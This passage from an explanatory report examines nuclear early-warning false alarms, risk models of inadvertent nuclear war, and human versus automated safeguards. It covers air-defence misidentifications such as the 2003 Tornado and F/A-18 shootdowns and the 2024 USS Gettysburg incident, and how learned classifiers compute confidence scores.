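| Russia | Land-based | 16 minutes | 11 minutes |
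| Russia | Submarine-launched | Almost none | Almost none |

Waiting for the second sensor takes about five minutes. Leaders have time for that when the missiles come from the other side of the world, but when the missiles come from a nearby submarine, the wait takes up all the available time.

The model also estimates how often officers would fail to clear up a false alarm in time. It assumes that they need 3.5 minutes on average, and that the time varies according to an exponential distribution, in which short times are common and long ones increasingly rare:

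P(alarm still unresolved) = e^(−decision time ÷ 3.5)

The formula gives about 0.3% of false alarms left unresolved with 20 minutes to decide, about 40% with just over three minutes, and all of them with no decision time. It assumes that resolving a false alarm takes 3.5 minutes on average, which may be optimistic. On 3 June 1980, NORAD called the data false after three minutes but didn't issue its formal assessment until the 29th minute.

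Leaders who can't wait for a second sensor must either act on one or absorb the first explosions. Waiting for the explosions is safer against false alarms, but only a country whose forces and leadership can survive an attack can accept it. Barrett and colleagues assume that both countries require two kinds of sensor in calm periods and accept one in a crisis. They concede that analysts dispute this and that governments may deliberately keep their rules vague.

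Bruce Blair described a version of this relaxation at NORAD. In a passage that Barrett and colleagues quote, he wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, meaning advance signs that an enemy might attack. Positive indications from any two justified a high-confidence report. In a crisis, intelligence already supplied one, so a single sensor was enough to supply the other. Blair added that NORAD would treat the unexplained loss of a sensor in a crisis as a positive indication. In principle, an unexplained radar failure during a crisis could therefore have led to a high-confidence report when no sensor had detected a missile.

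A crisis raises the base rate, but in the earlier example one sensor's alarm still had only about a 50% chance of being real. Calling that "high confidence" is misleading. A president who heard that phrase might treat the crisis as a further reason to believe the report and so count the crisis twice, which in this example would raise the president's estimate from 50% to 99.9%. Requiring alarms from both sensors in the same crisis would raise the actual probability to about 99%, even if 1% of their false alarms had a common cause.

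Unlike strategic planners, commanders of forces near the enemy accept more false reports in order to get faster warning. The 2011 instruction that Hayes examined calls this policy "assured" warning. The system reports a threat at once because short-range missiles arrive so quickly. This makes sense when the response is to take shelter, but the danger is that such a report may also influence people making nuclear decisions. In peacetime, operators in this network had to take two separate actions to release a report, such as pressing a button twice. A site commander could reduce that to one action in a crisis.

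### Estimates of inadvertent nuclear war

In an *inadvertent* nuclear war, a country wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate how often this would happen between the United States and Russia. The figures here come from the 28 June 2013 version of their paper.

Their fault tree starts with three kinds of false indication: an ordinary false alarm serious enough for a threat assessment conference, a lesser alarm that officers fail to resolve during a crisis, and a terrorist nuclear attack that looks like the work of the other country. War follows only if officers bring the indication to their leaders and the leaders launch. For one kind of false alarm, the model multiplies:

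war rate = rate of false alarms × P(leaders are called in) × P(leaders launch)

It then adds the rates for all the kinds. The probability of at least one such war in *t* years is 1 − e^(−rate × t).

The model bases the frequency of false alarms on American counts from 1977 to 1983, when there were between 43 and 255 missile display conferences a year and either zero or two threat assessment conferences. It assumes that the probability of a serious crisis is between 0 and 6% a year, most likely 2%, and that each crisis lasts 13 to 30 days. The computer drew 10,000 sets of values from these ranges and calculated the result for each.

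No leader has launched missiles on a false alarm, so Barrett and colleagues can't estimate the probability of a launch from past launches. They begin by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then apply Bayes' rule to the cases in which no launch followed. After *n* such cases, the average estimate is 1 ÷ (n + 2). They count one case in calm periods, the Norwegian rocket, which gives an average of one in three, and none during a crisis, which gives one in two.

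As a simplified example, suppose that serious false alarms occur once a year and that none of the previous 32 reached the leaders. The chance that the next one will is then 1 in 34 on average. Multiplying that by a one-in-three chance that an alarm reaching the leaders causes war gives a war rate of about 1% a year.

| | Mean probability per year | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch in calm or crisis | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
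| Leaders would launch only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

If the annual probability stayed constant for 50 years, the low end of the range in the first row would mean about a 1% chance of inadvertent war in that time, and the high end about 97%. The absence of such a war doesn't narrow the range much. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without one is statistically compatible with any annual probability up to about 8%.

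The estimated risk depends heavily on the model's assumption about leaders. It is hard to believe that a president who received a report of an attack in a quiet week would launch one time in three, but the method can't produce a lower average from a single case. Halving the number of false alarms also cuts the estimated risk by less than half, because with fewer past cases in which officers stopped a false alarm, the model raises the chance that the next one reaches the leaders.

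The counts of false alarms are also questionable. In the model, officers hold a threat assessment conference when a second sensor confirms the first, but no sensor had detected anything in November 1979 or June 1980. No year in the data has more than two such conferences, yet Odom, in his 1978 memo, called the PARCS error the third in six months. The model also treats the Russian system as equivalent to the American one and assumes that the rates of around 1980 still applied in 2013. It may overstate the Russian risk in calm periods, because Soviet doctrine, by Podvig's account, emphasized launching only after nuclear explosions. But Barrett and colleagues think it might understate the total, because it leaves out many ways the system could fail.

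The model's comparisons between policies are more useful than its totals. Keeping missile submarines far from the other country's coast would give more warning of an attack. If one country did this, the model's median yearly risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.5%, and if both did, to 0.3%. Taking forces off alert half of the time would reduce it to 0.7% if one country did so, or 0.5% if both did. The benefit of moving submarines depends on each side believing that the other has moved them, and a country could exploit that belief to prepare a surprise attack from close by.

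The engineer Martin Hellman estimated the chance of nuclear deterrence failing from any cause at roughly 1% a year. His figure is similar to the model's median but supports it only weakly, because Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from him and he was estimating a broader class of wars. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* makes the more basic objection that published estimates rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty, and that analysts often don't know whether a proposed remedy would raise or lower the risk. In his later report for RAND, a research organisation, Barrett found no sign that the American government consistently used any method to assess this risk.

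### The dispute over human safeguards

Brown admitted to Carter that the alerts of June 1980 had further weakened his confidence in NORAD's computers, but he remained confident in the people who read the data. In the Department of Defense memo of 7 June, he wrote that the "human safeguards" had worked well, and that the system had enough of them to prevent irreversible action on inconclusive data. Hart and Goldwater agreed, and thought the system as a whole had worked properly because people had corrected the errors of its electronics.

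After the officers recognised the false data, there was "an air of confusion" while they looked for its source. Senators Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers could have handled a real attack during such an episode. They also doubted that checklists could cover every situation, or that training taught controllers when to trust the checklist and when to use their own judgement.

According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan saw the false warnings as symptoms of more serious flaws in the design of the command system. Officials blamed a 46-cent chip or a person with the wrong tape, which let them fix that one fault and go on believing the system was foolproof. Sagan regarded the alerts as "normal accidents", a term for failures that complex systems will keep producing because their parts interact in ways nobody foresees. Marshall Shulman, a State Department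 adviser, had complained in 1979 of complacency in the handling of false alerts.

Blair criticized American war plans for making launch under attack a standard option in the late 1970s. He argued that this weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation that an attack was in progress or had already struck. An officer may be as careful as before and still have less time and less evidence to judge an alarm.

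The two sides were partly answering different questions. Brown could point out that officers had recognised every false alarm, while Sagan and Blair were asking whether they would recognise the next one under worse conditions. A short run of successes is weak evidence that they would. The American counts for 1977 to 1983 include six threat assessment conferences. None led to a launch, but none of the alarms behind them occurred during a crisis like that of 1962. If each conference had the same 39% chance of ending in disaster, all six would still end safely about one time in twenty, so the record is statistically compatible with a chance that high. The true figure is surely much lower, but six successes alone can't establish that.

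The officers in June 1980 relied mainly on direct sensor data to reject the false numbers, so they were not a safeguard separate from the sensors. A plan that requires a decision before data from the second sensor arrives would therefore weaken both the human check and the technical one. On this point, Blair's argument is stronger than Brown's assurance.

### Does an officer add an independent check?

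Human judgement adds most when the person can disagree with the machine. Automation bias, excessive trust in a machine's output, makes disagreement less likely. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that it can cause even knowledgeable users to make obvious mistakes. The opposite error, *algorithm aversion*, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence for it.

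As an invented example, suppose that an officer checks the joint alarm with a 9% chance of being real, and that an officer who studies the evidence rejects 90% of false alarms and 5% of real ones. An alarm that the officer accepts then has a 48% chance of being real. If an equally skilled officer accepts the alarm without studying the evidence in half of all cases, that chance drops to 15%.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest experiment in a security setting. It surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to identify aircraft with advice from either a human or an AI system. Descriptions of how much testing the adviser had undergone varied between participants.

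Horowitz and Kahn expected people's reliance on AI to rise and then fall as they learned more about it, and the results fitted that pattern. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to reject its advice, those with a little experience relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. Reliance also varied with the difficulty of the task, general trust in AI and how competent the adviser was said to be. If the pattern holds for warning officers, a short introductory course could be worse than none, because it might give them confidence in a system without teaching them how it fails.

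Horowitz and Kahn argued that the general public was a suitable sample because they saw no reason for soldiers to identify aircraft differently. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tests that assumption with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and a demographically similar public sample from several countries. Participants first identified a target on their own, then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer.

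This design separates relying on advice too much (giving up a correct answer because of wrong advice) from relying on it too little (keeping a wrong answer despite correct advice). Comparing how people respond to the algorithm and to the human analyst shows whether they defer to machines in particular or to advice in general. The findings are limited, but they suggest that military education and experience with AI affect how people use such advice, so the public may be a poor stand-in for trained officers.

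In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found the opposite of automation bias. People gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own information. They also put in less effort when the AI's confidence was high. This second finding is more worrying for a warning system, since an officer needs to look hard at the evidence when a false alarm comes with high confidence.

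For fact-checking, the three economists recommend letting the AI decide when it is confident and passing uncertain cases to people, together with the AI's prediction. In missile warning, that policy would have removed Petrov from the decision in 1983, because the Soviet system gave its false report the highest level of confidence. The policy suits work where there are many cases and each mistake does little harm.

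None of these experiments reproduces the conditions in a warning centre. The participants faced no danger and hadn't spent years watching harmless alarms. Long experience of false alarms might make officers too sceptical, as Brown feared in 1980. Training can include simulated faults that the machine reports with high confidence and simulated attacks that it reports with low confidence. It also helps to have officers record their own reading of the sensor data before they see the machine's assessment.

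### Taking reversible steps first

When an alarm remains doubtful, commanders can use a *graded response* instead of choosing between doing nothing and launching missiles. They begin with reversible steps that protect their forces, and take more serious steps only as the evidence of an attack gets stronger.

| Step | How to reverse it | What the other side might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Open a conference call | End the call | Probably nothing |
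| Send crews to bombers and start engines | Shut down the engines | Activity and radio traffic at the bases |
| Launch an airborne command post | Land the aircraft | An unusual flight |
| Launch bombers without orders to attack | Recall them by radio | Many aircraft in the air |
| Fire ballistic missiles | Impossible | The attack itself |

The last step differs from the others because nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a disarmament organisation, points out. A two-phenomenon rule can therefore allow engines to be started on a warning from one sensor but require warnings from two before leaders consider a launch. Hart and Goldwater also wanted to separate the people who decide whether an attack is under way from those who respond to it. This would keep the decision away from a commander whose bombers are at risk and who therefore has a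 reason to believe the alarm.

The earlier steps still carry a risk. The other side can see the aircraft being crewed but doesn't know that a faulty chip caused the alarm. It may respond with precautions, which the first side may take as evidence that the alarm was real. Although each side could reverse its own steps, together they could create a crisis in which an alarm from a single sensor might be enough to act on.

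The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained about this kind of danger after the false alert of November 1979. In a secret message to Carter, he called the episode "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was particularly alarmed by press reports that America's top leaders had not heard of the alert at the time. The American reply dismissed parts of his message as "inaccurate and unacceptable", and Moscow called that reply unsatisfactory. The National Security Archive considers it unclear whether Soviet intelligence had detected the alert or Soviet leaders only read about it in the American press, so the exchange doesn't show that the precautions set off a Soviet reaction. The two governments still handled the aftermath badly, even though they had days to write each message.

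A prompt explanation over a direct line could reduce the risk, as could steps that are hard to see from outside. But if the other side discovers preparations that were hidden, it is more likely to see them as preparations for a surprise attack.

### Commitments to keep humans in control

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Richter and Tom see this as a sign that Chinese leaders recognise the need for safeguards against unauthorised use, and they think China is unlikely to adopt automatic retaliation. In 2021 an expert writing in the Chinese military's newspaper cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as a warning against automatic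 retaliation.

The 2022 commitment and the 2024 affirmation are political statements, not treaties. They contain no means of verification, a later government can abandon them, and neither includes Russia. The word "informing" in the 2022 commitment covers the information given to leaders, and so arguably warning systems, but the 2024 affirmation covers only the decision itself. A country could fully comply with the affirmation while a computer detected the missiles, classified them, merged the sensor data and gave the president a single assessment with three minutes to respond.

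## How air-defence systems misclassify aircraft and false radar tracks

Air-defence crews already work with computers that classify targets, and they have a minute or less to respond. Inquiries into several of their mistakes, including the shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003 and 2024, are public. In most of these cases the radar was tracking a real aircraft, but the system or its crew misidentified it.

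### How a rule-based classifier assigns a label

A rule-based classifier compares each radar track with stored *profiles*, which set limits for known threats. The radar computes an object's height, speed, heading and angle of climb or dive from a series of echoes. The system also sends an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. If the measurements fall within a profile's limits and no valid reply arrives, the computer labels the object as that threat. It then recommends that the crew fire or, in an automatic mode, starts the engagement itself.

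Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles, has a profile for *anti-radiation missiles*. These weapons home in on radar transmissions, so they threaten the battery itself. Patriot's actual limits are secret, but invented ones show how an aircraft coming in to land can match such a profile:

| Measurement | Broad profile | Narrow profile | Descending aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
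| Speed | 150–1,200 m/s | 600–1,200 m/s | 230 m/s |
| Angle of descent | More than 2° | More than 10° | 3° |
| Heading | Within 15° of the battery | Within 5° of the battery | 4° off |
| IFF reply | None | None | None |

The aircraft fits the broad profile, but it is too slow and its descent too shallow to fit the narrow one. But the narrow profile would also miss a missile if it were a slow anti-radiation missile or one that started its dive late. Widening a profile, like lowering a detection threshold, therefore reduces missed threats but increases false alarms.

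Both profiles count a missing IFF reply against the aircraft. The computer registers no reply whether the object has no transponder, has a broken one, or has answered a receiver that isn't working.

### The Tornado over Kuwait, March 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The pilot and navigator died instantly. The fullest public account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's Board of Inquiry.

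The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen showed an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them. The system queried the track and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The Tornado had just begun its descent and was at 17,938 feet (about 5,500 metres).

The profile's criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began descending towards the airfield. The Board found the criteria too broad and thought they should have been much tighter, based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

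A reply in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, would have prevented both the misclassification and the launch. Ground crew had tested the Tornado's Mode 4 before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times. But the Board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission, and it concluded that the IFF equipment had a fault. It ruled out external damage and navigator error. The most likely explanation was a failed power supply, since some power failures gave no warning in the cockpit. The Board recommended further work on how the equipment could fail.

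The battery could also have queried the Tornado in Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used, but nobody had loaded the codes. The Board called this a contributory factor. A Mode 1 reply could have identified the aircraft if only the Tornado's Mode 4 had failed, but the codes would have made no difference if the power failure had disabled the entire transponder.

The battery was also isolated because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they lacked a wider picture of the airspace. The Board thought this picture would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft without a working IFF. The isolation may also explain why the battery had no Mode 1 codes, in which case the late equipment weakened two checks that appear to be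 separate.

The crew had about a minute to decide. The Board believed that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. According to FlightGlobal, they were monitoring up to 50 tracks, and the battery had engaged a real ballistic missile the day before. That success may have made the crew more ready to believe they were under attack again.

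*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, a 2004 American military news report, gives US Central Command's simpler explanation that the transponder's failure led the Patriot system to misidentify the aircraft. The British Board listed eight contributory factors, and its account explains more, because a failed transponder can't make an aircraft look like a missile unless the system's missile profile is wide enough to include aircraft.

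### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. The system did its main job well. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or casualties. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1.

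At that ratio, a missing reply is weak evidence that an object is hostile. If transponders had failed on 1% of the sorties, about 410 friendly flights would have been silent, along with the nine missiles, so about 98% of the silent objects would have been friendly. The Board gave no failure rate in its public summary, but it said that Mode 4 had performed "very poorly" and that this was no surprise after many training exercises. It was puzzled that nobody had had the resolve to fix the problem.

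Rare errors also accumulate over many encounters. With 41,000 flights and about 60 Patriot batteries, there were up to 2.5 million encounters between a battery and a friendly aircraft. One error per million would have produced two or three mistaken engagements. The true number of encounters was lower because no battery could detect every flight, but the Board reasoned in much the same way. Patriot batteries actually fired on two friendly aircraft, which were a tiny share of the flights but two of the eleven targets in the Board's account.

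The Board blamed part of the problem on Patriot's design for heavy missile attacks. The system was largely automatic, and its operators had learned to trust the software. That approach makes sense when dozens of missiles arrive together and people can't judge each one, but it is much less suitable when many friendly aircraft are flying.

Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice during a field evaluation in March 2000, according to the Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. Philip Coyle, formerly the Pentagon's chief weapons tester, told the association that the radar was excellent and should be able to distinguish an aeroplane from a missile, but he was less sure that the software used the radar's information properly.

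On 24 March 2003 a Patriot battery locked its radar onto an American F-16 in preparation for firing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. The Defense Science Board also lists an incident in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery because the aircraft's crew mistook the battery for an enemy missile site.

### The F/A-18 and the possible ghost track

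On 2 April 2003, a Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Patriot system had classified the jet as a ballistic missile, an error harder to explain than the one in the Tornado case. A ballistic missile falls steeply from a great height and much faster than an aircraft normally flies, so even fairly broad criteria for identifying one should exclude an F/A-18.

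A military investigation found that two Patriot batteries mistook a U.S. Navy jet for an incoming Iraqi missile and that soldiers violated launch procedures. NBC News reported in *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* that the published summary gave no reason for the batteries' mistake. Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that the summary took more than 20 months to appear.

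One possible cause is a *ghost track*, a radar track that corresponds to no real object. In *Blue On Blue* (2004), an investigation for a Texas television station, Riggs described an internal Army report on false missile tracks at a Patriot battery in Jordan and said the Army had not shared the report with units in Kuwait. His later reporting, quoted in the Military.com post *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004), described hundreds of ghost missiles on Patriot radars before and during the invasion. Soldiers had only unreliable mobile phones to check these tracks with other batteries.

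Patriot had detected false targets before 2003. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*, a review of the 1991 Gulf War, counts at least 60 false missile alarms in addition to Patriot's false detections.

According to MIT Technology Review, Theodore Postol of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a co-author of the study of the Soviet Oko satellites, suggested that the ghosts might arise when batteries close together picked up one another's radar signals. The system would have turned these signals into false targets and associated them with real aircraft nearby.

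The radar would get the distance wrong by matching an echo to the wrong pulse, as with the moon at Thule. Suppose an aircraft is 30 km from battery A and about 8 km up. A pulse from battery B bounces off the aircraft and reaches A 667 microseconds after A has sent its own pulse. If A treats this as the echo of its own pulse, it places the object 100 km away on the same line of sight, at a height of about 26 km.

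The ghost can also appear to fall. If the two radars' clocks run at slightly different rates, the delay will change from pulse to pulse. A difference of less than seven parts in a million is enough to shorten the delay by 6.7 microseconds every second, which makes the ghost seem to approach at 1,000 metres a second and lose about 260 metres of height a second. The aircraft's IFF reply wouldn't correct the mistake if the computer matched the reply to the aircraft's true position and left the ghost without one.

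This would explain both the "missile" label and the agreement between the two batteries, since each radar could have created a ghost for the other. The second battery's report would then not have confirmed the first, because the same interference would have caused both. Even without interference, two batteries with the same radar and software are far from independent.

An air-surveillance radar at Barter Island, Alaska, reported so many false targets that it overloaded the regional operations centre. The false targets came from birds and radio interference, some of it from neighbouring radar sites.

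Postol's explanation of the F/A-18's loss is still a hypothesis. It requires the two radars' signals to have been similar enough for one radar to accept the other's pulse, and the timing to have drifted steadily for long enough to form a track. The Defense Science Board doesn't mention interference in its public summary, although its full report is classified. The Board cautions that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed. Investigators have established that two batteries misidentified the aircraft and that soldiers broke procedure. Patriot radars probably produced ghost tracks during the war, but no public evidence shows that one appeared near White's aircraft at the critical moment. The software problem Coyle suspected could also account for the mistake.

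### USS *Gettysburg*, December 2024

The cruiser USS *Gettysburg* directed air defence for the ships around the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, it fired two missiles at two Navy F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier. Its crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni group that had attacked the ships shortly before. The two aviators in the first jet ejected before the missile hit it. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the ship also targeted a third jet but didn't fire.

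The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the Navy's investigation at length on the equipment. Four systems that should have helped the crew recognise the aircraft were degraded:

| System | Normal purpose | Condition that night or in the preceding weeks |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | Identify friendly aircraft | Intermittent failures, including out-of-date displays, missing encrypted replies and replies that did not match shared radar tracks |
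| Link 16 | Share the positions of ships and aircraft | Repeated outages, including one of about three hours that evening |
| SPY-1 | The ship's main radar | Reduced coverage during a helicopter landing, until shortly before the launches |
| E-2D Hawkeye | Watch the airspace from above | Problems with the aircraft's radar |

The fault in the Tornado case was in the aircraft, but the *Gettysburg*'s faults were in its own equipment, so the F/A-18s may have answered every query correctly without the ship's crew seeing the replies. An out-of-date display is particularly dangerous because operators can mistake it for a working one.

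The crew on watch changed shifts while the jets were returning, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators didn't know about the IFF malfunction. Air Force Times quotes the investigation on the crew's "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. People on the ship also thought that all friendly aircraft had landed. The ship's track data listed the two jets as "unknown" instead of "friendly".

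Neither Air Force Times nor The War Zone explains how "unknown" became "cruise missile", or how much of that change the computer made. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a post on the naval blog Station HYPO, suggests that ships under attack had to destroy anything not positively identified as friendly, and that Mode 5, the newer encrypted IFF, was the last check before firing. Its reconstruction is partly conjecture, but it fits the known events. Under such a rule, an IFF failure on the ship could put every returning aircraft at risk.

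Around the time of the first launch, the strike group's military lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what others had identified as a missile, so at least one display in the group correctly showed it as a friendly aircraft. Then someone on a voice circuit called, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the strike group's watch still did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

Investigators held the *Gettysburg*'s captain responsible because his decision was wrong given all the information available to him. They called it "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'*. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group and had taken no part in planning that night's strikes on Yemen.

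U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the Navy's short public summary, lists poor joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion, but doesn't mention the equipment. That omission is misleading, because a Navy official told The War Zone and other outlets that the IFF problem involved software and affected ships across the fleet. Another official said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident on correcting deficiencies in Aegis, the combat system that connects these ships' radars and weapons. Better-trained officers might have caught the mistake, but the faults had deprived them of much of the information they needed.

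### Iron Dome and the machine guns, March 2018

On 25 March 2018, sirens sounded in southern Israel and Iron Dome, which shoots down short-range rockets, launched a salvo of interceptors in response to machine-gun fire. Hamas was holding a live-fire exercise in Gaza, and nobody had fired a rocket. Ahronheim (2018), in *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction*, reports 10 interceptors, while The War Zone's *Watch Iron Dome Accidentally Launch 11 Interceptors At Machine Gun Fire* reports 11.

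The Israeli military's preliminary investigation found that the Iron Dome system was set to a very high sensitivity. Asymmetric Dialogue's *Iron Dome Accidentally Launch 11 Interceptors At Machine Gun Fire* (2018) quotes Brigadier General Zvika Haimovich, who said that the object "acted like a ballistic missile in every way" and seemed to be heading for the community of Zikim. A bullet fired at a steep angle follows an arc, as a rocket does once its motor has burned out. A radar could still tell them apart because the bullet's echo is weaker, but a more sensitive setting may accept that echo. It is unclear from Haimovich's explanation whether the setting affected detection, classification or the decision to fire.

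He also said there had been "neither a human nor technical error". No component seems to have failed, but people had chosen the setting, and it was the wrong one for an evening of heavy gunfire near the border. In the crew's defence, they had five seconds to decide, and a missed rocket could have killed people in Zikim. Ten interceptors cost half a million dollars, by Ahronheim's figure of $50,000 each.

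The Jewish Chronicle's *Iron Dome detected machine gun fire across the border, officials say* reports that the interceptors self-destructed when they couldn't find a target, and that analysts could see from the data that these were the only explosions in the sky. The army acknowledged 40 minutes after the sirens that there had been no rockets. But it still fired tank shells at two Hamas positions, according to The Times of Israel's *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing*, possibly because it believed that Hamas had aimed the gunfire at Israel.

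### Possible repairs and their costs

These cases involve five different failures, and fixing one may not help with another. For instance, tightening Patriot's anti-radiation missile profile might have saved the Tornado, but a false track that falls like a ballistic missile would still match a narrow ballistic missile profile.

| Failure | Case | Possible repair | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
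| The profile is too broad | Tornado | Fit the limits to the weapons the enemy has | May miss an unexpected weapon |
| The system treats missing data as hostile | Tornado and *Gettysburg* | Test IFF after take-off and show operators when the receiver fails | Equipment can still fail after the test |
| Interference creates a ghost track | F/A-18 (unproven) | Separate the radars' frequencies and compare tracks with a different kind of sensor | Needs coordination and working links |
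| A lost link removes a cross-check | Tornado and *Gettysburg* | Apply stricter firing rules while a battery or ship is isolated | May leave it exposed to a real attack |
| The crew have too little time to question the label | Iron Dome | Test the settings beforehand against gunfire and other harmless activity | Can't cover every situation |

Under the British recommendations, every aircraft would complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, and engineers would modify the Tornado so that any failure of its IFF transponder triggered a cockpit warning. Procedures for flying home without IFF already existed in 2003, but crews could use them only if they knew it had failed. The Defense Science Board also wanted safe return corridors, where batteries would expect friendly aircraft. These help even when IFF fails, but an enemy who learns the routes could exploit them.

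The Board's main proposal for Patriot was to give operators more control, which it recognised would require changes to the software, displays and training. More control helps only if operators have evidence besides the computer's label, because automation bias makes a label alone hard to reject. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made the decision to fire, but they had very little information besides a missile symbol and the lack of an identification reply.

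Crews would also benefit from seeing how soon the object could arrive, computed from its measured speed. The battery engaged the Tornado at a range of 25 km, according to FlightGlobal. An aircraft flying at the 230 metres a second assumed earlier would need almost two minutes to cover that distance, compared with about half a minute for a missile flying at 800 metres a second. A crew who saw the longer figure could wait for the track to change or for another battery to answer, provided they still had time to fire if the object kept coming.

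## How learned classifiers respond to faulty sensor data

After the loss of the Tornado, investigators could criticise Patriot's missile profile because engineers had written its limits down. A learned classifier's rules are spread over thousands or millions of numbers set during training, so nobody can look up the brightness or speed at which it will classify a reflection as a missile. Engineers have to find out by testing, and broken sensors can produce far more kinds of bad data than any test will include.

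### What the public record shows

American officials describe machine learning in missile defence mostly in broad terms. In written testimony to the House Armed Services Committee, Collins (2026), the director of the Missile Defense Agency, said his agency was embedding it "across the kill web", the network that connects sensors to weapons. The benefit he named was better use of weapons and resources during large raids, which is a different job from deciding whether a detection is a missile. At the same hearing, Berkowitz (2026), the assistant secretary for space policy, said an AI-enabled command system would manage Golden Dome, the planned US missile defence, but he did not mention classifiers.

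The capability in the testimony closest to a threat classifier is Advanced Object Classification, which the agency tested in the summer of 2025 on the early-warning radar at Clear, Alaska. Collins called it a "huge success" and said that a contract to install it at all the upgraded early-warning radars was on the way. He didn't say whether engineers had written its rules by hand or fitted them to data.

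The record on warning satellites is just as limited. *Space Force operationally accepts SciTec Forge missile warning ground system* (Oxford, 2025) reports that on 23 September 2025 the Space Force accepted new ground software for processing missile-warning data at Buckley. The contractor, SciTec, claims to use machine learning throughout, but this does not establish whether any of it labels launches. HigherGov's *Next Generation OPIR*, a commercial summary of the 2026 budget request, says the Space Force wants machine learning to reduce operators' mental workload as they combine data from old and new satellites. HigherGov also lists an Army project, Machine Learning for Army Integrated Fires, among the additions Congress made to the 2024 budget.

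Trade reports can make plans sound like equipment in service. Space Systems Command's *The Guardian's Edge* gives an application that helps warning crews determine a missile's type as an example of what AI tools "could" include. *Space Force Adopts AI Framework to Strengthen Decision-Making* (Edwards, 2026) summarises this example without the "could".

In September 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, asked for software to merge radar, satellite, video and intelligence data and display the results within five seconds. According to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026), the software should produce "confidence-scored alerts" for analysts, for people supervising a largely automatic process, or for automated use. The unit also complained that existing tools have trouble telling closely spaced objects apart.

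American forces are buying and testing learned software for use near the stage where detections are labelled. None of these official statements identifies a learned missile classifier in service, gives an error rate for one or explains how one handles data from a broken sensor. Secrecy could account for all of these omissions, since details such as error rates would be useful to an adversary.

### How a classifier arrives at 73%

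A neural network, the usual kind of learned classifier, takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel over several frames. It multiplies them by weights, adds constants and passes the results through more layers like this. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the correct class usually gets the highest score on the example data.

A formula called *softmax* then turns the scores into percentages:

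confidence in a class = e^(score of that class) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all classes

Suppose an infrared detection gets a score of 3 for "missile" and 2 for "reflection". Since e³ is about 20.1 and e² about 7.4, the confidence in "missile" is 20.1 ÷ 27.5, or 73%. With two classes, the confidence depends only on the gap between the scores, so the formula shortens to 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap)).

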